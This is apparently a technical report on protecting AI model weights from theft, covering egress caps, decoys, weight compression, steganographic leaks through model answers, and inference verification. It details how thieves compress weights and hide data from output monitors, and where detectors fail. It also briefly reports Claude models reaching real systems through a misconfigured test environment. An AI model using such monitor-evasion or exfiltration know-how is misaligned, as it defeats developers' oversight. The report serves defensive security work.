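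Too much secrecy can also slow the defenders. Mandiant often finds that a company cannot tell which machine an alarm refers to because nobody keeps a complete list, and that missing network diagrams can greatly slow an investigation. If the weights can be transferred in a few hours, that delay could let the thieves finish before anyone stops them. It seems better to keep an accurate map of the network, restrict who can open it, and raise an alarm when somebody opens it without an obvious reason.

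Making inside information go out of date is more reliable than trying to keep it secret. Rinberg and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, and new encryption keys when a model moves from training to serving customers. A login that a former contractor sold last month would then no longer work, whatever else the buyer knows. This doesn't stop an insider who still works at the company, because they can get new credentials.

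Secrecy works best when the secret is small and changes constantly. Rinberg and colleagues' method re-runs a random sample of a model's answers to check whether the model produced them. The method still works if the thief knows everything about it except which answers it will check. If 1% of the answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 1%. This is the same calculation as in the simple model of detection, with answers in place of days, and it fits better here because the sampling is random. It does not hold if the thief can predict or influence which answers are checked, or can take everything in a single action.

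### Decoy files

A decoy is a file, account or password that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. Because no employee should touch it, an alarm from a decoy is much less likely to be false than one from a busy server, so staff can act on it sooner. Decoys work while the intruder is still searching, before any weights have left.

If a developer stores four decoys alongside one real set of weights, an intruder who can't tell them apart and tries them in random order has an 80% chance of touching a decoy first. With nine decoys, the chance is 90%. An intruder who knows which copy is real has no reason to touch a decoy, so decoys are weakest against well-prepared groups.

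Convincing decoy weights are also hard to make. A full-sized decoy takes up terabytes of storage, and the inference servers load the real weights every day, so an intruder could tell which files are real. Professional intruders look for traps, as Icefog's operators did when they checked that a machine belonged to a real victim. A thief in a hurry might still copy a decoy and lose hours of transfer time, but the developer shouldn't rely on that.

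Decoy passwords are cheaper and may work better. Mandiant saw intruders take dozens of powerful credentials from a company's password stores in a single session, and saw others search stolen code for passwords and keys. Someone who collects credentials in bulk is likely to pick up a decoy, and trying it would reveal the intrusion even if the thief already knew where the weights were. Decoys may not catch a bribed employee, who can use a valid personal login and has no need to try other passwords.

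At least a few employees will know which items are decoys, because they have to create and maintain them. Keeping that group separate from the people who can read the weights would make it harder for one dishonest employee to leak both the weights and the identity of the decoys. Backup software and security scanners open files automatically and will set off false alarms unless the developer excludes them. A decoy also only makes detection earlier; it does not speed up the response. If an intruder touches a decoy ten minutes before reaching the real weights and the transfer takes six hours, a security team that takes a day to respond will still be too late to stop it.

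## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secure environment in a given time. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre only if somebody carries them out or sends them through the internet connection. If physical security holds, only the connection remains, and the developer controls its capacity. At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a link between data centres, a one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to transfer. At 100 megabits per second, it takes 22 hours, even if nobody recognises the transfer as theft.

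Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research post. He gave a 25% chance that a developer could use upload limits fairly cheaply to make it impossible to steal the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence. Both figures are informed guesses. Greenblatt wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject.

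Anthropic put a version of this into practice 15 months later. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that many of the company's new controls follow established practice elsewhere, but describes the limits on outgoing data as experimental and "preliminary". They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed. It said that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction. The work had an immediate benefit because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could restrict it.

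The 2025 report gives no rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take under those controls. Anthropic promised at the time to keep improving them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still listed controls against weight theft among its ASL-3 protections.

### The highest safe rate

Suppose the weights take up M bits, a thief can make them c times smaller before sending them, and the defender needs a time t to notice the transfer and stop it. The thief has to send M/c bits. At a rate R, that takes M/(c × R). The defender wins if this is longer than t, so the highest safe rate is:

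R = M / (c × t)

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. For a one-terabyte model, the formula gives these limits, with the equivalent daily totals in brackets:

| Compression factor | One hour to detect and stop | 24 hours to detect and stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 Gbit/s (24 TB a day) | 93 Mbit/s (1 TB a day) |
| 16× | 139 Mbit/s (1.5 TB a day) | 5.8 Mbit/s (63 GB a day) |
| 100× | 22 Mbit/s (240 GB a day) | 0.9 Mbit/s (10 GB a day) |

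A model three times the size would allow three times the transfer rate. The formula assumes the thief reaches the weights instantly and can then use the whole connection, which is the right worst case for a well-informed group. Response time matters as much as compression. A team that can stop a transfer in one hour instead of 24 can allow 24 times the rate, which more than offsets the advantage a thief gains by compressing the weights by a factor of 16.

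The rate in the table must apply to all exits combined. If a developer has ten sites and caps each at 139 Mbit/s, an intruder with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in six minutes. The developer can give each site a tenth of the rate or have all the sites share one allowance. Backups, logs and administrators' connections also count towards the total. So do legitimate transfers of weights between data centres, but any useful cap would block them, so they need an exception that somebody has to guard.

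Limiting outgoing data is harder when a model runs on a cloud company's machines, because that company owns the network connections through which data leaves. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security and names nine kinds of control, from multi-factor authentication to penetration testing. The list doesn't include a limit on outgoing data, though Anthropic doesn't present it as complete. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them, but didn't say whether any of these affected its limits on outgoing data.

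### How small a thief can make the weights

The compression factor is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies it from the thief's side. In the paper's threat model, an intruder has taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as its customers need, so the intruder hides the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts the intruder controls. The model assumes the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day.

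This is a much slower theft than a hit-and-run, and the 0.1% is an assumption. Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days it takes as:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the intruder controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The paper sets c to 1/32, so c is the fraction of the file that remains after compression, although its definition as the "multiplicative reduction in model size" suggests a number above one. A compression factor of 32 goes in the denominator, as in the formula for the highest safe rate.

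One example is a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. With assumed upper limits of 200,000 accounts and a tenth of all bits, a service that only sends text would leak 600 MB a day. The theft would take more than 16 years without compression and about six months with it. Compression would also raise the chance of going unnoticed from about one in 400 to more than four in five. If the average user also received one image a day, the theft would take about four months without compression and under four days with it.

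Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some factors that would help the defender. A more active intruder is easier to notice, and compressing a huge file would put a load on the developer's servers that monitoring might detect.

The researchers then tested how far compression can go. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to run fast. A thief can compress a model further, accepting damage and repairing it later. The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries from a shared list, stored some corrections, and retrained the model after unpacking it. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

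| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% | None |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% | None |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 50 million tokens |
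| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 50 million tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% | 50 million tokens |

The main result is the one at 1.15 bits, where Qwen2-1.5B lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16× compression, but from 16 bits per weight it is nearer 14×. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model that started from random weights and had the same retraining scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. (Anyone checking the original table should know that its "low compression" rows are the most heavily compressed ones.)

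This is good evidence that a thief can shrink a small model a great deal, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at 11× compression, but it got only a twentieth of the retraining, so we can't tell whether the larger model was harder to compress or just needed more retraining. A thief who had gone to the trouble of stealing a frontier model would presumably pay for more retraining.

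The paper's highest figure, 160×, is for Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues found that the average difference between the compressed and original weights stayed small down to 0.1 bits per weight, but they lacked the resources to run full tests of the compressed model. Small errors in the weights can add up through the layers, so 160× is an extrapolation and may not give a working model. The abstract's claim that attackers could reach 16× to 100× "with minimal trade-offs" is also much stronger than the test scores support. Even the 1/32 compression ratio in their calculation is more aggressive than the level at which Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points.

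For a developer setting a cap, 16× is a reasonable working figure for compression, and 100× is a precaution against better methods. Both figures assume a file stored at 16 bits per weight, but companies often serve models at eight or four. If the one-terabyte file already uses eight bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 makes it only seven times smaller. It is safer to base the cap on the number of weights. A trillion weights at 1.15 bits each take up about 144 GB, however the developer stores the original.

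### Weights that resist compression or keep changing

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens, with a penalty that made the rows of its weight matrices less alike, leaving fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress, though the measurements were noisy. If the stolen file were larger by the same amount, an hour-long theft would take 62 to 66 minutes. Most developers could gain more than six minutes to respond by improving their alarms.

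A bigger problem for a cap is that a thief can copy an unchanging file in pieces, weeks apart, and still fit them together. Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to prevent this in December 2023, and Greenblatt included a version in his post. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same model. For example, swapping two neurons and all their connections changes the file but not the model's answers. A server could shuffle its weights this way every few minutes or hours with little overhead. Customers wouldn't notice, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle would no longer fit together.

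If shuffling worked perfectly, the developer could leave detection out of the formula and set the cap just low enough to stop a complete copy from leaving between two shuffles. With a one-terabyte model, hourly shuffles and a cap just under 139 Mbit/s, a thief who could compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size would have to start again every hour, even if nobody noticed the theft.

Brown and colleagues found that an intruder can largely undo the shuffling by converting each version to the same standard form before copying it. They tested this on part of one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which then needed only a few dozen steps of retraining to become useful again. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They describe a way to do it layer by layer but ran only some of the steps, so nobody knows how much effort it would take on a frontier model. They also tried adding noise to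 the weights as a defense. This increased the error in the conversion by nearly 50% and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, but they thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out.

They conclude that shuffling is not enough on its own. It could still be worth adding as an extra layer, because the intruder has to do the conversion on the developer's servers, and Greenblatt thought that might be hard to do unnoticed. Shuffling does not stop a hit-and-run group that can copy the whole file between two shuffles, so it also requires a cap on how much data can leave.

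### Customers need the same connection

A developer can't cap outgoing data below what its customers need. Rinberg's blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. On those figures, a cap just high enough for customer traffic would allow the whole uncompressed model to leave in a day.

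The post's traffic estimate contains an error. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token that is 2 TB, not the 500 GB given in the post. Correcting this and keeping the post's other assumptions puts OpenAI's output at about 4 TB a day. A commenter on the post used other public figures to suggest 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 TB, and noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report mentions "multi-terabyte" weights. These are all outsiders' guesses, but they put a day's traffic and the size of a model in roughly the same range.

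That is worse for the defender than Greenblatt had hoped. He argued that a developer expecting to generate vastly more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training, so a model's lifetime output would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights and might even be similar in size. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of his post calls similar size a "core assumption" of the method. A popular model that sends out its own size in text every day will exceed that within its first week. The estimate for OpenAI covers all its models, and the most capable one will account for only part of the traffic. But for a busy commercial model, a cap now seems able to delay theft by hours or days, and probably can't rule it out.

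Limiting outgoing data is much more promising for an unreleased model, which may also be the most valuable one to steal. It has no customers, so almost no data needs to leave. Greenblatt suggested that researchers who use such a model heavily should work on machines at the same site, with a separate limit on what those machines can send out. A developer could then set the cap on outgoing data low enough that stealing the weights would take months.

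A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out legitimate traffic, and another commenter on Rinberg's post asked whether someone wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Someone surely would, so a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods, plus whatever can pass as normal traffic. If that comes to a tenth of the cap, the theft takes ten times as long. Rinberg agreed but defended the stricter calculation, which assumes the thief can use the whole cap, because it holds whatever the intruder does and a limit on a cable is simple enough to check. A developer can also handle busy periods without making the cap useless, by allowing short bursts above the normal rate while enforcing a fixed total for the day.

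### Compressing the answers instead

The cap can be tighter if there is less legitimate traffic. In Greenblatt's design, the powerful model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs both there and in an outer data centre. The weaker model predicts each word of the powerful model's answer. When it predicts well, the inner centre can send very little data, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to rebuild the text exactly before passing it to the customer. Customers' prompts never have to leave the inner centre, and the powerful model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay there too.

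Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far language models can compress chatbot output. On real chatbot conversations, a small general model reduced the text to 18% of its size. Small add-ons trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, brought this down to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. Asking the powerful model to rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible cut them to about 4%, though the customer then no longer gets the original wording.

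In their most extreme method, Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and asks Claude Opus, a larger one, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Haiku then uses the answers to revise its solution. Only those answers, ten bits in total, have to leave the inner data centre. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, this let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

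These results probably overstate how well the method works. Rinberg and colleagues gave Opus the correct solutions to refer to while it answered, which a real service wouldn't have. Haiku also did nearly as well on several of the easier tests when it answered its own questions. On one set of school maths problems, it solved 19% alone and 23% with help from Opus, so most of the improvement came from checking its own work.

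Rinberg's post estimates that, under a cap that just fits customer traffic, a theft that takes one day with uncompressed text would take five to ten days with lossless compression and 20 days with brief rewrites. The question method would extend this to 250 days if it always worked, but it isn't ready for use, according to the post.

Those figures assume that only the defender compresses. Suppose the developer compresses 1 TB of daily text answers to 100 GB and caps outgoing data at 100 GB a day. A thief who can make a one-terabyte model 14 times smaller needs 17 hours to move the resulting 72 GB or so. The two kinds of compression nearly cancel out. Rinberg and colleagues argue that weights are generally harder to compress than text. This is true for exact copies, but a thief can accept a damaged one. Compressing the answers is still worth doing, because without it the same theft would take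 under two hours.

The table of safe rates shows how much a developer with 1 TB of daily text would need to compress it, before allowing for busy periods. If the developer can stop a theft within an hour, it needs no compression against a thief who compresses the weights 16×, and about 4× against one who compresses them 100×. Exact methods can already achieve 4×. If stopping the theft takes 24 hours, the developer has to compress its text as much as the thief compresses the weights, which would require brief rewrites or something more drastic. Stopping thefts faster would probably be easier than persuading customers to accept rewritten answers.

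Compression requires the inner and outer data centres to make exactly the same predictions, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can make an answer impossible to decode. An intruder could also use the same techniques to get more information out per bit.

These measures help little with pictures, sound or video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives 30 minutes of video a day needs tens of thousands of times as much data as one who only reads text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce media, so that a tight limit can apply to the language model alone.

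### Small files and other ways out

A cap protects only large files. Greenblatt expected a cap to work less well for cheaper models, which have fewer weights and produce far more text. Some valuable files are smaller still. Companies often adapt a public model to their own needs with a LoRA, a small add-on file that holds only the changes. In an example from Rinberg's post, an office that sends out 1 GB a day could lose a 100 MB add-on in 2.4 hours without exceeding its normal traffic.

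The same could happen to frontier models if developers find ways to get equal performance from fewer weights. An intruder with enough time on the developer's servers might also train a smaller imitation there and steal that instead. Training it would take a lot of computing power, so this approach suits a long, quiet intrusion better than a brief one. A developer should recalculate its cap whenever it releases a smaller model or researchers publish a better compression method.

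Someone who carries the weights out on a storage device avoids the cap completely. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a group that has bribed a technician may find this easier than any network attack. Greenblatt's strictest design therefore has one entrance and thick walls, and equipment never leaves. Staff work in groups of five who watch one another, and guards search them on the way out. The outgoing cable physically cannot carry more than a certain amount of traffic, which several independent devices measure, ideally from different manufacturers. Few companies could run all their inference servers this way, especially in rented space, but a developer might manage it for one site that holds an unreleased model.

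Unplanned connections are a more ordinary danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after reaching the internet through a misconfigured test environment that another company ran. The incidents show that an environment can have an exit its users don't know about, though they had nothing to do with stealing weights. A cap on the known exits doesn't limit what leaves through an unknown one, so developers need to keep searching for new connections after the cap is in place.

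Greenblatt notes that an intruder who has taken over the servers could also leave the weights in place and run the model there, without the developer's monitoring. An egress limit would hardly affect this, since the model's outputs are tiny compared with its weights. But the intruder would lose access to the model as soon as the developer shut them out, so a client who had paid for a permanent copy would not get one.

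## Checking model output for hidden data

An egress limit has to leave room for answers to customers, so an intruder who controls an inference server can still try to hide the weights in those answers. Many sentences can answer the same question well, and the intruder can encode data in the choice among them. An accomplice who asked the question and knows the code can then read the data from the reply. Hiding data in ordinary-looking output is called steganography.

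The obvious defence is to filter outgoing text. In 2024 Karvonen proposed using a language model to flag improbable answers. That would catch a server sending raw pieces of the weights, which would read as gibberish, but it could miss data hidden in fluent text. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if ordinary cryptography works, for every practical filter there is some way of hiding data that it flags hardly more often than honest text. The hiding scheme in the proof is inefficient, so the theorem doesn't show what a real thief could do. The amount that anyone can hide depends on how unpredictable honest answers are, so the defender can reduce it by making them more predictable.

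### Tokens, sampling and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and software turns the scores into probabilities. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 50% and "sofa" 20%. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling.

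The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In one common method, the software uses the seed to generate a random bonus for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the calculation, because these inputs almost completely determine what an honest server sends. Customers still get varied answers because each request can have a new seed.

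The same prompt and seed can produce slightly different output because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens still matched when the original run and the check used the same seed, and that the rest typically had only two or three alternatives.

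How consistently a model repeats its output depends a lot on serving conditions. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, all the answers that had been identical so far continued with the same token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8%.

### How inference verification works

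In the inference verification scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the server that passes messages to and from customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and checks them by re-running them on a trusted copy of the model.

The verification server processes the recorded prompt and answer in a single pass and works out, at each position, which token the seed should have produced given the text so far. It doesn't generate a new answer because, after one harmless mismatch, the two texts could diverge and the rest would no longer be comparable. If the recorded token differs from the expected one, the server estimates how likely rounding differences were to cause the mismatch. Rounding can plausibly explain a recorded token that scored just below the expected one, but the server flags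 a token that scored far below it.

This check also limits how much data a thief can hide without triggering it. A position where the check would accept k tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits of hidden data, so a position with only one acceptable token can carry none. In the paper's simplified model, 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. The average limit is then 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the server could send any token. The check's main advantage over a text filter is that this limit doesn't depend on guessing the thief's method.

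The plausibility score did not work well enough alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random bonus. In their main results, an implausible token counts as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight or so, and as "dangerous" if it ranked lower.

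### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues had four open models, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, write up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for hidden data, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. They calculated this from the tokens that the check would accept, without staging a theft. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for those prompts, and a real thief would probably hide less. The check performed slightly worse on prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and nobody has measured how much deliberately awkward prompts would raise the limit.

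The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably right, because the charts show the rate as a percentage of honest tokens. About 5% of honest 500-token answers would then contain a wrongly flagged token, compared with practically all of them at 1%. Even 5% is too many to investigate one by one, since a service sending out 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB answers would wrongly flag about 25 million of its 500 million daily answers.

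The paper also describes a one-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of daily traffic, and says that verification extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without verification. The intended figure must be 1,000 gigabytes, which the paper also assumes elsewhere.

With that correction, an intruder who could use all of the traffic would get 1 TB out in a day. If only 0.5% of the traffic can carry hidden data, the intruder gets out 5 GB a day, and the theft takes 200 days. The intruder can shorten this by first compressing the weights, by the same factors of 16 and 100 as in the table of egress limits.

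| Size of the stolen file | Without verification | With 0.5% of capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 1 day | 200 days |
| 16 times smaller | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 100 times smaller | 14 minutes | 2 days |

Verification still makes the theft 200 times slower in every row, but 16× compression removes about 94% of the time verification adds. Twelve days may be long enough for a security team to find the intruder, but not for the model to become obsolete.

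The factor of 200 also overstates the benefit of verification, because the baseline is a server that can send anything, including gibberish that a simple filter would catch. If only a tenth of the bits in text can carry hidden data, as Brown and colleagues assumed, an uncompressed theft would take ten days without verification and still take 200 days with it, so verification would slow the theft by a factor of 20.

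### From a score to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flagged tokens should set off an alarm, and over what period. That choice is difficult. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the strictest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. In simulated streams of 250 answers, at least 98% of the honest streams set off the alarm. The policy also completely missed one of their two test attacks, because the altered tokens counted as suspicious rather than dangerous.

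The high number of false alarms is roughly what one would expect from a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token. A stream of 250 answers contained at least 50,000 tokens, so the test would wrongly flag about five or more tokens. A developer who used the token test as an alarm by itself would soon stop paying attention to it, though Rinberg and colleagues never claimed that it could be used that way.

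Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a detector that adds up weak evidence across answers. It first learns from trusted traffic how often an honest answer contains a mismatch too wide to be a near-tie. The evidence then starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a wide mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest server's answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the detector fixes before seeing the answer. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 4. An answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If the server is honest and 10% of its answers contain a wide mismatch, these multipliers average 1 (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6). If half the answers contain one, the evidence passes 200 after about 11 answers.

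The alarm goes off when the stake has grown to 200 times its original size. A bettor with no advantage has at most a 1-in-200 chance of reaching that point, however long the game lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm. The real detector averages seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of "wide".

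The detector raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. When the attacker knew the seed, it caught the faster leaks on two conventional models but missed many of the slowest. It caught almost none on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

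This result is worrying because many large models have this design. The two models had more honest mismatches that could hide a leak, but four models are too few to show that the design is the reason. Each detector also learned from only 250 honest answers, half of which were used to estimate q. A developer could use millions, which would allow a less conservative q and might help detect slower leaks. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, hardware and software stay like those in the trusted sample, so a developer would have to recalibrate after many routine changes.

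### What has to hold, and what the method ignores

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an intruder may completely control the inference server, but that several other parts of the system are safe:

- The verification server runs its code honestly and does not itself become a way out for the weights.
- The log contains every message that actually left, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the verification server will check.
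- The intruder cannot choose or influence the randomness.

The paper contradicts itself on whether outsiders can choose the seed. Its main text allows this, but an appendix warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker can manipulate the randomness. It is safer for a developer not to let customers set seeds, which the paper also recommends.

These assumptions are hard to meet for a company that already has an intruder. If the same administrator account can access the inference servers, the log and the verification server, one stolen login could defeat the scheme. But the verification server is easier to protect than the others because it doesn't have to be fast, can run simple code that rarely changes, and needs to send out little more than its verdicts.

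The method doesn't cover physical theft of equipment or side channels such as the timing of replies. It also checks only the model's answers, so egress limits have to cover every other network route, including staff connections and backup systems. Unless the developer holds back each answer until the check is complete, the method can only detect a leak, not prevent it.

The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model in which a smaller model drafts tokens and the larger one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token to which the larger model assigns a high enough probability, which could leave more room for hidden data.

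### Cost and use

Checking should take little computing power. The verification server can process a finished answer three to ten times as efficiently as a model can write one, and it needs to check only a sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of those answers. Checking that many every hour would cover about 0.06% of the 500 million daily answers in the earlier example. Hourly checks matter against a brief intrusion because a weekly audit would find the leak after the group had gone.

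The engineering is probably the larger expense. The developer has to update the verification server with every change to the live system and protect a log of customers' conversations. The developer could also reduce the variation that occurs without tampering. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a serving system that generates tokens quickly, checks them with a calculation that gives the same result every time, and goes back if they differ. An intruder who controlled the server could switch off that check, so the developer would still need the separate verification server, but with less variation it could check a smaller sample.

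Verification can also justify its expense by finding faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went undetected for weeks. Their version of the method could detect within 300 tokens that a provider was running a model at reduced numerical precision. They have released code that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

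No developer has publicly said that it uses inference verification against weight theft. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of both 2025 papers and of the 2026 follow-up, which shows interest but not deployment. The best hint of deployment is in the acknowledgements of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, where they thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings" without naming the organisation.

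### Value against a hit-and-run group

A group that wants to leave within days would probably not choose this route first. Stealing the weights in one day would require control of every server that produces the 1 TB of traffic, and enough customer accounts to collect the answers. A group with a hundredth of the servers would need 100 days for an uncompressed model, or about six days with 16× compression, even if nobody checked the output.

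Hiding weights in model output becomes more attractive as a developer closes other routes. Once egress limits and monitoring make a direct transfer slow and conspicuous, output to customers is the one large flow of data that nobody expects to be blocked. Verification makes this route too slow for a group in a hurry, which then has to risk a direct transfer, bribe someone to carry out a disk, or give up. It also limits what a group could gain from a hidden leak left running after its operators have gone.

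Checking model output offers little protection for small secrets. On one of the mixture-of-experts models, the new detector missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Such a key could decrypt a stolen backup of the weights, so backup keys should never be on an inference server.

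## Keeping intruders from reaching the weights

Egress limits and output checks slow down a thief who has already reached the weights. Other controls can keep the thief from getting that far, and they suit brief intrusions because they work without anyone having to react.

In the earlier example, the group finished copying the weights an hour before the developer could cut off access. A control that delayed the group by two hours would let the developer cut off access an hour before the copying finished. Responding two hours faster would have the same effect, but the developer would have to do so at whatever hour the intruder arrived, whereas it can install the control years in advance.

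Delaying an intruder only helps if somebody notices the intrusion, and even controls that block people outright need detection as well, because an intruder can keep trying. An intruder with a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent barriers has about a 3% chance of passing all five. With 30 unnoticed attempts, the chance of getting through at least once rises to about 61%. The barriers also have to be independent, because if one administrator account can switch off all five, an intruder only needs that account.

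Detection matters most before a raid, when a group may be making failed attempts or keeping a foothold for months, while preventive controls already in force matter most during the raid. Prevention and detection also make each other more effective. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 controls as a mix of the two, and explains in its longer report that restricting access to the weights leaves less activity to monitor.

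That report, from May 2025, is a useful example of such controls in use. Anthropic planned its more than 100 new controls around six kinds of attack. Four are ways of getting in, through employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks or cloud systems. The other two are turning limited access into wider access and getting the data out. The report explains only a few of the controls in detail, so outsiders can see what Anthropic has installed but not how well it works. At the time, 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had expected to need.

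### Copies, networks and approvals

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives a thief fewer places to look and lets the developer concentrate its defences. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, although this was likely to become less common. Someone who steals such a laptop avoids every barrier around the data centre. Anthropic restricts where staff can store weights. Having fewer copies is less convenient for researchers and leaves less spare capacity if a server fails. This approach fails when software makes copies that nobody has thought about, such as automatic backups, so a developer has to keep searching for them.

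Dividing a network into separate parts keeps an intruder on an ordinary office computer from connecting directly to the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic does this. However, a developer that serves the public can't isolate those machines completely, because customers' requests have to reach them. Isolation also tends to weaken over time as staff add connections to get their work done, and an intruder needs only one of those connections.

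Two-party authorisation means that no one can approve access to the weights alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier model security* recommended two-party authorisation for the whole industry, arguing that large technology companies already used it widely and that even small AI companies could afford it.

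Making access expire matters as much as requiring a second person to approve it. A stolen account with permanent access can reach the weights at any hour. If the account's owner is approved for two four-hour periods a week, it can reach them for less than 5% of the week. Intruders who plan to leave within two days may have to wait for the owner to request access, or request it themselves and persuade a second employee to approve it.

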